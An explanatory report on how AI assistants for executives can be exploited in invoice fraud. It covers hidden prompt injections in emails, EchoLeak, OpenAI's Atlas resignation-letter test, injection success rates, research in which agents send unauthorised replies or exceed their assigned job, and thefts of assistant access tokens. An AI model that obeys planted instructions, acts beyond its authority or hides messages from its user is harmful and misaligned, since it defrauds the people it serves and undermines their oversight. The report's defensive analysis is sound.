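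Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails in one campaign, 87.7% of them sent to users in the United States. The senders posed as chief executives and other senior officers, and asked each company's accounts payable department to make an ACH payment of nearly $50,000. Each email began with a short note of approval in the executive's name, followed by an invoice for an annual subscription from ServiceNow, a software company that had nothing to do with the fraud. The invoice carried ServiceNow's branding and the name of the recipient's company. The email then showed a forged conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The criminals had registered a lookalike domain, with a hyphen in "service-now", days earlier.

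Microsoft found signs that the criminals had used generative AI to write the template, such as long explanatory comments in the emails' code, but could not tell how much of the content AI had produced. The emails also contained mistakes. The display name did not match the sending address, and some subject lines mentioned an "ACH Parment". The forged conversation lacked the dates and headers that a forwarded thread normally has. In it, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice straight to accounts payable, but the email with the invoice claimed to come from the executive.

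In *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026), the security architect Nick Tausek says that AI is making established frauds "more sophisticated and scalable". This campaign is better evidence of greater scale than of greater sophistication. Fraud on a large scale was already easy in the spring, when an automated business email compromise (BEC) campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to a quarterly review by Microsoft (2026).

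The FBI has little evidence so far that AI is behind most business email compromise (BEC). Victims mentioned AI in only 135 of the 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, and those 135 involved losses of about $30 million. But most recipients of a well-written email can't tell whether a machine wrote it, so that count is almost certainly too low.

### What the fraudster can expect to earn

A criminal deciding whether to attempt a fraud can estimate the expected profit, which is the chance of success multiplied by the sum they would keep, minus the cost of the attempt.

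A fraud can be worth attempting even when almost everyone who receives it deletes it. In a campaign like the one in August, criminals send a million emails asking for $50,000 each. Microsoft did not publish a success rate or the criminals' costs, so the other figures here are assumptions. If the campaign costs $20,000, or two cents an email, and the criminals keep half of what victims send after banks freeze some of it and accomplices take a share, a single payment would leave them $5,000 ahead. If one email in 100,000 works, ten companies pay and the criminals keep $250,000, for a profit of $230,000, or 23 cents an email.

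Suppose a criminal sends the imaginary manufacturer, whose chief executive can approve up to $250,000, a forged invoice for $200,000, and again expects to keep half. To get the money from an employee, the criminal must research the company and perhaps spend days on emails and phone calls, as the fraudsters did at FACC. If an AI assistant can approve the invoice itself, the criminal doesn't need to phone anyone. The table compares the employee and the assistant as targets, and every number in it is an assumption.

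| Target | Chance of success | Sum kept | Cost of trying | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who must be persuaded | 2% | $100,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| Assistant that can approve, as hard to fool as the employee | 2% | $100,000 | $300 | $1,700 |
| Assistant that can approve, easier to fool | 10% | $100,000 | $300 | $9,700 |
| Assistant that checks every invoice against company records | 0.1% | $100,000 | $300 | −$200 |

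In this example, the assistant makes the attack profitable, even if it is no easier to fool than the employee, because each attempt costs less. A criminal may be able to buy the same product and practise on it in private, which is impossible with a particular accounts clerk. A message that works on one company's assistant may also work on thousands of others that run the same software, until the maker fixes the weakness.

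The saving may shrink, though, because criminals can also use AI to carry on conversations with employees, which would reduce the $3,000 in the first row. And if the assistant only approves invoices while a finance officer releases the money, the criminal still has to get past a human.

The finance officer at the manufacturer would be in a worse position than the accounts staff who received the August emails. Those staff could look for a mismatched address or a forged thread, but the finance officer would see a genuine approval, made through the chief executive's real login, for an invoice in the company's own system. Instead of imitating the chief executive, the criminal would only have had to get a false invoice past the assistant, either by ordinary forgery or with instructions hidden in the document.

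### Where the comparison fails

The table's last row matters as much as the others, because an assistant could also check payment requests much better than a tired employee. It can compare the sender's full address with the company directory every time, even at six in the evening on 22 December. It can look for a purchase order and compare the bank account on an invoice with the one the company paid last year. Software could catch most of the errors that Microsoft found in the August emails.

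An assistant also has no career to worry about. The FACC team leader had noticed the wrong address, but the man she took for her chief executive had flattered her and forbidden her to ask anyone about it. A program with a fixed rule to block any payment when the address doesn't match would have stopped the first transfer, however senior the sender seemed.

This advantage depends on how the company sets up the assistant. Language models are trained to be helpful and follow instructions, so a model left to its own judgement may accept a plausible explanation for the wrong address, much as a deferential employee would. The assistant also needs reliable records to check against. If a fraudster has already persuaded someone to change the supplier's bank details on file, the forged invoice will match them.

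The chief executive's power to override a control is a harder problem. Executives sometimes need to make urgent, confidential payments, and if the assistant keeps blocking these, they will want a way around it. If an email in the chief executive's name is enough to switch off the check, a fraudster can send that email before requesting the payment.

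## Invoice fraud written for the assistant that reads the mail

In October 2026 criminals emailed fake invoices to financial controllers, who run a company's accounts. The visible text was ordinary business email compromise, but the emails also contained a hidden instruction for any AI agent that read the mailbox. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, saw the campaign on 22 October and reported it four days later on its blog, *Sublime thoughts*, in a post called *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*.

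*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emailed invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as co-founders or chief executives of the recipient's company and added a forged email conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained a hidden instruction for an agent to forward the message, with the invoice attached, to an address at the recipient's company that looked like an accounts-payable mailbox.

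Many companies would want an assistant to forward invoices, so the request wasn't obviously suspicious. Complying would still have helped the fraud, because an invoice forwarded from the financial controller's account looks as if the controller has seen it.

Trent doesn't name any agent that obeyed the instruction or any company that paid. When Sublime tried the message on several AI models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and others identified the email as an attack and recommended reporting it. The campaign is good evidence that criminals are trying this method, but not that it makes money.

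This kind of target was also fairly new. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real email was meant to trick security filters into passing a message as harmless. By early October, the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

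The one report of losses involves websites rather than email. According to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns in which hidden text on web pages led agents to make unauthorised payments. But an AI wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence that anyone lost money.

### Why a model may obey a stranger

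When an assistant summarises email, the model receives the owner's request and strangers' messages as one stream of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and the model is trained to give the owner's words more weight than a stranger's. But the labels are part of the same input, and the model can't summarise the emails without letting them influence its answer.

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so it never runs the contents as a command, but language models have no such separate channel.

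An attacker can hide the instruction from a person because a mail program displays a formatted page, while an assistant may receive the underlying text, including parts the page doesn't show. Microsoft (2026) has also seen invisible characters in a high-volume phishing campaign.

Current models reject most of the prompt injection attacks in their makers' tests, so the security training company Phishing Tackle goes too far in *Prompt Injection* (2026) when it writes that an assistant reads every message "with the same trust it gives your own instructions". The models rely on learned judgement, though, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until that judgement fails.

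### What one invoice could do

If one of these emails reached the imaginary manufacturer's chief executive at 6:40, the assistant would read it while preparing the seven o'clock briefing. If the hidden instruction worked, the damage would depend on which of the five powers the assistant had.

An assistant that can only read and summarise might still produce a false briefing, such as one saying that the finance director has already checked the $88,000 invoice. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint used hidden text to replace the real content of an email in an AI summary. In September, its researchers got a similar result with visible text. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that, in a test of six emails, forged content in an email thread could change the summary even when it contained nothing that looked like a command. Removing invisible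 text before the model reads an email is therefore useful but not enough.

The false summary is harder to catch because the assistant also chooses what the executive sees. If the financial controller writes at 6:50 to ask whether the invoice is genuine, the assistant could leave that question out of the briefing.

If the assistant can send email, it can forward a fraudulent invoice to the accounts department from the chief executive's real account and ask for payment that day. Nylas, which makes tools for connecting software to email, points out that a user can delete a bad draft with one click but can't recall a sent message. It estimates that 80% of useful email-agent work doesn't require permission to send.

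An assistant with approval rights could accept the $88,000 invoice in the finance system, since the amount is well below the chief executive's $250,000 limit. ReversingLabs quotes Ben Gibney, who led Forcepoint's September study, as saying a summariser that can send emails or approve requests is "a much higher-severity target".

If the assistant can release payments as well, the money could be gone before the chief executive reads the briefing. The assistant could also leave the bank's confirmation out of the next day's briefing, which would delay discovery past the hours when a bank can most easily freeze a transfer.

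### EchoLeak and the resignation letter

Researchers had shown most of these steps before criminals tried them. In June 2025 they disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an email that, even if the recipient never opened it, could make Copilot send company files to the attacker when it later read the mailbox during a routine task. Hive Security reports an official severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and describes EchoLeak as the first attack requiring no click to be demonstrated on an AI system in commercial use. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

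EchoLeak was a way to steal data. In December 2025 OpenAI described a test in which the agent in Atlas, its web browser, acted in a user's name. The attacker, another AI model that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses, placed an email containing instructions in the test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. After OpenAI updated the agent, it recognised the attack and warned the user.

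That letter would have embarrassed an ordinary employee, who could have explained it the same day. But a resignation letter from the chief executive of a listed company might move the share price before anyone phoned to check. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that month that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Some weaknesses are in the software around the model, so better training can't fix them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams breaking AI agents in about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, found that other browser extensions could fake a user's click in Claude for Chrome and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on the "Act without asking" setting, this happened silently.

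### How often attacks succeed in 2026

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection. The figures below come from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, from The Decoder for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
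| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content the agent processes | 3.77% |

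How well an assistant resists attack depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6, from February, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated software through a screen, which is how an assistant might reach a finance system. Persistence also matters, because a criminal whose first email fails can send a different one.

OpenAI's results depended on where the attack came from. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override the model's instructions. The 3.77% failure rate was for attacks that arrived through material such as emails, web pages and files, which is the route that matters for an executive's inbox. TechRepublic cautions that these rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and aren't the probability of a real breach.

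Defenses against prompt injection have improved rapidly but unevenly. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar setbacks. But on the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 2.6% of the time, less than half the rate for Opus 4.8.

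Even a 2% or 4% success rate can attract criminals if the payoff is large enough. If, as assumed earlier, an attempt on an assistant costs $300 and criminals keep half of what they steal, an $88,000 invoice would bring them $44,000, and they would break even if about 0.7% of attempts worked. Several of the rates in the table are well above that. The comparison is rough because a real fraud also has to get past the company's other controls.

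### Forged permission

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a paper from May 2026, argues that most defences address the wrong problem by trying to separate instructions from data, so that a model follows its owner and treats everything else as information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no strange command, so the right response depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An assistant that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

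The paper borrows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker can misrepresent one of them, for instance by claiming permission that the owner never gave. An attacker can also argue, without misrepresenting any of them, that the action is in the owner's interest, perhaps because an important client is about to leave.

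Their central argument is mathematical. Suppose an assistant receives an email saying that the chief executive has approved an invoice. On one day the claim is true and on another it is forged, but the email and everything else the assistant can check are identical. The assistant must then approve the invoice with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It will approve the forged invoice with probability *p* and wrongly refuse the genuine one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A cautious assistant that approves only a tenth of such invoices will refuse nine out of ten genuine ones.

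The proof applies only when the two cases look identical to the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that extra verification can remove the ambiguity and that they haven't shown such cases exist in every system, so the paper's title overstates the theorem. They also predict that fully autonomous agents will often face this trade-off, because attackers can invent endless situations and each check covers only some of them. This seems plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

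### What happened in the experiments

For their first experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's prompt injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely tell them apart. Given one email of each kind, Prompt Guard 2 would rate the one with the false claim as more suspicious 59% of the time and Prompt Guard 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

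When the user had asked only for a summary and an email contained the false claim, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply 54.0% of the time. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did so 88.2% of the time. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 older-style attacks written by people, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. Training against familiar attacks apparently did little to improve the model's judgement about permission and may have harmed it.

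In one experiment, one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails intended to make another send a reply its user hadn't authorised. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts and revised its email after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user giving permission. The best emails also worked, unchanged, on Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and GPT-5.4 (63.3%).

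When the attacker could use only persuasion, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but that figure is less reliable because the attacker sometimes broke the rules by claiming permission.

The experiment made things harder for the assistant than a good product would. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, which told it to send messages directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. The assistant had a tool for sending email but none for looking anything up. An executive's assistant can usually search the mailbox, so it could check whether a message supposedly from the executive is in the sent folder, where a forged one won't be. The models tested are also older than those now on sale.

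Newer models aren't necessarily better at judging claims of permission, even when they have become better at spotting planted instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection. It also reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

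### Making the risk tolerable

In one of the same experiments, a rule that an executive can add in a minute made assistants much less likely to send unapproved messages to outsiders. A colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a message to an outsider that the assistant's principal had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the principal added that external communication needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

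Agents were also less likely to exceed their assigned job after seeing normal requests. In 300 other scenarios, a user gave an agent a limited job and someone then asked it to do something outside that job. Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no earlier requests to compare, but only 7.0% after seeing some legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can influence those early requests may be able to teach the agent the wrong limits.

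A rule in the assistant's instructions works only if the model follows it. Nylas recommends putting limits in ordinary program code, which injected text can't override. If the code has no function for releasing payments, no email can make the assistant release one. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to data theft. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that the company treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or secrets, and that attacks succeeded 50% of the time before its fixes. One fix detects when ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to an outsider. Blockchain News reported that ChatGPT then either shows the user exactly what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

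Another design divides the work between two agents. Agentic CPA, a site about AI in accounting, suggests that an agent with no other tools should read each invoice and extract only the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. A second agent, which can act, receives those four items and never sees the email, so a hidden instruction to forward the message would not reach the agent able to carry it out.

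These measures support Sublime Security's view that prompt injection is a risk to manage because nobody can fully prevent it yet. Companies already accept that employees will sometimes fall for fraud, so they limit what any one employee can do alone. By the same reasoning, an assistant could be acceptable as long as its mistakes stay small enough to reverse.

That works less well for an assistant with all five powers. In the two-agent design, the first agent would correctly copy a supplier's name, a number, a date and $88,000 from the false invoice in the October email and pass them on. The second agent would still need to find out whether the company had ordered anything. Trent recommends that people handle payment releases and changes to suppliers' bank details, and confirm them by phone.

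## Stolen executive accounts: Microsoft's leadership mailboxes and a chief executive's assistant put up for sale

An intruder who has taken over an executive's account can instruct the assistant directly, without having to trick the model into following hidden instructions in an email. The assistant treats whoever is logged in as its principal, so it will search the mailbox or draft a payment request for a thief as readily as for the chief executive. Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't help much, because the intruder's requests can be ones the executive might well have made.

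Russian spies broke into the email of Microsoft's senior leaders in late 2023, in an attack that involved no AI assistant. In February 2026, a seller on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer and the AI assistant on it. The Microsoft case is much better documented, but the British one is closer to the risk an executive with an AI assistant now faces.

### The program that could open Microsoft's mailboxes

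On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its corporate email. The US and British governments say the group is the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft told regulators it had removed the group's access by about 13 January, so the group had access for roughly seven weeks.

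The spies got in by guessing the password to an old account that Microsoft had used for testing. The account had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

Microsoft (2024) explained that the spies got from a test account to the leadership's email by taking control of an old test application that still had high-level permissions in the company's main systems. They used it to give their own programs a role that lets software open mailboxes. Companies have ordinary reasons to grant such permissions, for example to let video-conferencing software work with people's calendars. Unless someone limits the permission, it can cover every mailbox in the organisation.

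An AI assistant reads an executive's mail through the same kind of permission. Passwords and phone codes didn't protect the leaders' mail at Microsoft, because the spies' programs had separate logins. Companies usually notice when a secretary leaves and take back the keys, but nobody had revoked the permissions of a test program that was no longer used. Microsoft now advises customers to look for unused programs that have powerful permissions, and to restrict each program to the mailboxes it needs.

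The spies opened what Microsoft called "a very small percentage" of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and copied some emails and attached documents. Microsoft did not immediately comment to Fortune on which leaders were affected, or how many. At first the spies were looking for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard, presumably to learn how much Microsoft knew.

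### What the spies did with the emails

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the spies had reached its source code. By March, it had found that they had reached some of it, along with some internal systems. Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems. The emails contained passwords and other secrets, some of which customers had sent to Microsoft, and the company warned those customers as it found their secrets. It still had no evidence that the spies had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

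In April, CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency order from the federal cybersecurity agency, told US government agencies that the spies had taken some of their correspondence with Microsoft and were using login details from it to try to enter customers' systems. Affected agencies had until the end of the month to work out what the emails contained and reset any exposed passwords. Microsoft later confirmed that the spies had also accessed customers' emails, according to ITPro's *Microsoft confirms customer emails were accessed during Midnight Blizzard breach*.

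So reading alone did a good deal of harm. Nothing public suggests that the spies sent a message in a leader's name or approved anything, but what they read helped them get into other systems and put organisations at risk whose own security had not failed. They had to search a large amount of email for passwords, while a thief who steals an AI assistant may find many passwords in one place.

### The assistant on BreachForums

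OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can use its files, its browser and any accounts the user has logged in to. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. On 22 February 2026 a user called "fluffyduck" on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, advertised complete control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a British industrial automation company. The company had between 11 and 50 employees and about £800,000 in assets. The seller wanted $25,000 in cryptocurrency and was open to offers.

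Simonovich (2026), in *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*, lists what the buyer would get:

- all of the chief executive's conversations with OpenClaw, its stored memory and the login for its control panel
- the company's database, including customer contacts, cash-flow scenarios, labour rates, purchase orders and shift patterns
- access to the company's website and the systems behind it
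- credentials for the chief executive's Telegram bot and for Trading 212, a share-dealing service for which he was building a trading program
- details of his household, wife, children, hobbies and family contacts, which he had told the assistant

The seller added that the chief executive was still using the assistant: "he's talking to it as I am writing this".

Simonovich argues that the assistant was the main selling point, because it had already gathered what a buyer would otherwise spend weeks looking for. OpenClaw keeps its conversation logs, contacts and keys in unencrypted text files, so anyone who controls the computer can read them. The listing only partly supports this argument. Its title lists control of the computer, the database and administrator access before the assistant's chats, and a buyer might have paid for any of those without the assistant.

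It's also unclear whether the offer was genuine. The seller had joined the forum that month and had ten posts and a reputation score of zero. The detailed list of database tables suggests the seller had obtained something, but Simonovich reports neither a sale nor any test of the access. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells a product that blocks OpenClaw.

An asking price also doesn't show what anyone would pay. The $25,000 is about a fifth of the average loss per business email compromise complaint to the FBI, so a buyer could easily recover it with one ordinary payment fraud. But a company with £800,000 in assets might not have that much in the bank.

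Some other evidence suggests that assistants are exposed in this way. In the same month, malware stole keys and memory logs from an OpenClaw assistant, according to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data*, another of the organisation's AI-written summaries. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, quickly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. An outsider could read every credential those assistants used and months of their owners' private messages. The seller could therefore plausibly have had what the advertisement offered, though this evidence doesn't confirm it.

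### What an assistant adds to a stolen mailbox

An assistant's memory can contain things the executive never sent to anyone, which a thief would not find in the mailbox. The chief executive of the imaginary manufacturer may have asked the assistant to compare the costs of closing two plants, or to help write a letter dismissing the finance director that was never sent. A thief could read the assistant's history in an afternoon, while Joyti De-Laurey learned her employers' private affairs by working beside them for years.

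The assistant may also be logged in to the finance system, the file store and the signature service. Someone who steals only a mailbox still has to get into each of them, often past a separate login.

How easily a thief can take these credentials depends on the product. OpenClaw keeps them in a file on the user's computer. If the executive used Muse or a dot, a thief who got into the laptop probably wouldn't find a list of passwords, but could still tell the assistant to use its access. Approval prompts before a message is sent don't help much, because whoever is logged in can approve them. A face or fingerprint scan is better protection, because a thief with a stolen login can't supply the executive's face or fingerprint.

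A simulated attack in Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) best illustrates the other advantages, fast search and a familiar style. Testers at Barracuda, which sells email security, started with control of an ordinary employee's account that included Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They asked Copilot who the company's executives were and found a conversation between the employee and the chief executive. Copilot then drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's usual style. The message carried a link that gave the testers control of the chief executive's account.

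There the testers asked Copilot for a reminder of recent financial emails. Within seconds it produced a summary that included a $247,500 payment awaiting final approval. Copilot drafted an email to the finance team, in the chief executive's style, asking them to change the recipient's bank details. The team changed the details and sent the money. The testers had arranged to receive the finance team's confirmation themselves, so the chief executive never saw it.

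The fraudsters who targeted FACC invented a secret takeover and needed 92 emails to keep up the story. Barracuda's testers needed only a short request to change the account number, because the payment was real and the finance team was expecting it.

Barracuda presents the simulation as evidence that an assistant makes an intruder faster and more effective. That is likely, but Barracuda gives no timings for the same attack without Copilot, so the test doesn't measure the difference. The simulation was also a controlled exercise, so it can't show how often a real finance team would change the bank details without phoning the supplier.

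A thief could also copy the whole mailbox and have a different AI model search it. In a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Using the victim's own assistant still has one advantage for the thief, because a question to Copilot looks like normal use, while copying thousands of emails can set off an alarm.

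Barracuda concludes that assistants help intruders make better use of the privileges they have stolen but don't give them new ones. This is true of Copilot in the simulation, which could access only what the account's owner could, but less true of an assistant with all five powers. Barracuda's testers had to persuade the finance team because the chief executive's mailbox couldn't be used to change a supplier's bank details. An assistant with a login to the finance system might have made the change for them, giving them a privilege that the chief executive had but the stolen mailbox alone did not provide.

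An intruder can also use the assistant to hide information from the executive. O'Reilly points out that whoever controls an agent can filter out messages and change its answers before the user sees them.

### One supplier, many executives

The company that makes an assistant may hold access tokens for thousands of customers. A thief could steal them all at once rather than break into executives' accounts one at a time.

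This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft to handle sales enquiries. Drift relied on tokens to reach its customers' other systems, as an executive's assistant does, though it was not one itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the thieves first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

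Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from companies' accounts with Salesforce, whose software stores customer records. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

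Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were potentially affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number probably lies between these figures, because the higher one includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the lower one leaves out victims that stayed silent or hadn't yet noticed.

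Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves had used Drift tokens to read mail in only "a very small number" of Google accounts, whose owners had connected them to Drift. A similar theft from a company that makes executive AI assistants could expose much more email, because nearly every customer would have connected a mailbox.

Suppose that breaking into such a company costs a criminal group $350,000 and gives it tokens for 700 chief executives. That is $500 each, compared with the $3,000 assumed earlier for researching and persuading one employee. The group might have only 12 days to use them, the time between the first Drift thefts and the cancellation of the stolen Drift tokens. It would then have to get through nearly 60 mailboxes a day, which would be hard for a few people to do by hand. An AI search of the kind Barracuda demonstrated could pick out the mailboxes with a large payment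 pending.

A theft in 2026 came closer to this. A small company called Context sold an AI office suite with agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder entered its cloud systems in March, probably took some users' tokens, and used one to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel was not a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" for the product's permissions.

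Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The Context breach may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*. If the employee had been the chief executive, the intruder might have started with the company's most valuable mailbox.

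All these victims were slow to learn how far the damage went. Context hired a forensic firm in March and believed it had stopped the intrusion, but learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who used Drift with Salesforce were affected, and Google's investigators found the email thefts two days after publishing their first report. Microsoft also had to revise what it had said about its breach. If the maker of an executive's assistant announces a small, contained breach, the executive would be wise to revoke the assistant's access anyway.

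Thefts from suppliers have continued. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that three more software companies disclosed hacks in November and that attackers were collecting AI access tokens.

### What different intruders want

Intruders who get control of the same assistant may use it in very different ways.

| Intruder | Aim | Most useful powers | Time needed |
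|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Money | Approving and signing, or sending if someone else releases payments | Hours or days, until the bank can no longer recall the money |
| Extortionist | A secret the executive would pay to protect | Reading | Long enough to make one copy |
| Spy | A continuing view of plans and contacts | Reading | Months or years |
| Trader on inside information | News that will move a share price | Reading | Until the company publishes the news |
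| Insider | A decision in their favour, or cover for something they have done | Approving, and choosing what the executive sees | Often years, a little at a time |

Executives give an assistant read access more readily than any other power, and read access is what extortionists, spies and traders want most. Stopping the assistant from approving requests or making payments does a lot to discourage thieves but very little to discourage these other attackers.

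Many thieves don't yet seem interested in an executive's powers. In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that malware was stealing customers' active Claude sessions. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the thieves were using up the customers' paid allowances to get free computing. Thieves who don't check whose sessions they have stolen may already have access to a chief executive's assistant without knowing it.

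The supply of stolen logins is large. On 2 August, someone released data on the messaging service Telegram that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Okta, which sells login software, found that the data included 9,213 login tokens for Google accounts, 1,763 for Microsoft accounts and 164 for Anthropic accounts that had not expired by that day. Some may no longer have worked, and Okta doesn't say how many belonged to executives. But a buyer could use an AI model to search such a collection for job titles, much as Barracuda's testers asked Copilot to find the company's leaders.

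Other criminals rent phishing services. Microsoft seized 50 websites belonging to one such service, EvilTokens, which had reached 12,000 Microsoft 365 inboxes, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens Operation Behind AI-Powered Cybercrime*.

An extortionist would value parts of the BreachForums listing that a payment fraudster might ignore, such as the chief executive's family details and private conversations. Cancelling the assistant's access stops a thief from making more payments, but the thief keeps any data already copied. De-Laurey's remark to Scott Mead about things getting "dirty" suggests she knew what her copies of his emails could be worth. An assistant that deletes old conversations would leave less to copy, but it would also be less useful to the executive.

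Spies have good reason not to touch the payment system, since a missing $200,000 would start an investigation and end their access. They might still use the assistant to control what the executive sees, for example by keeping a security team's warning out of the morning briefing. The spies who broke into Microsoft's mailboxes were looking for what the company knew about them, so such a warning would have interested them.

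People who trade on inside information need the same secrecy, but for a shorter time. In September 2024 the SEC accused a British man of breaking into executives' email accounts at five listed US companies and trading on their results before they were published, making about $3.75 million in profit. An assistant that had helped a chief executive prepare the results could summarise them for such a trader in one answer. If the imaginary manufacturer's shares aren't traded, a trader would care only about its dealings with listed companies, perhaps a large order or a takeover offer.

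An insider already has much of what other attackers have to steal. De-Laurey knew how her bosses spent their money and who would accept an order from her, and lacked only the power to sign. An employee who can submit invoices needs only the chief executive's approval, and might get that by asking the AI assistant from an unlocked laptop.

Insiders may have motives other than money. A manager who is the subject of a complaint would benefit if the assistant gave that complaint a low priority. The IT staff who run the assistant may be able to change its settings or read its history without logging in as the executive, which would give them more access to the chief executive's affairs than most directors have.

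## Harm without an outside attacker: a deleted inbox and a blackmail experiment

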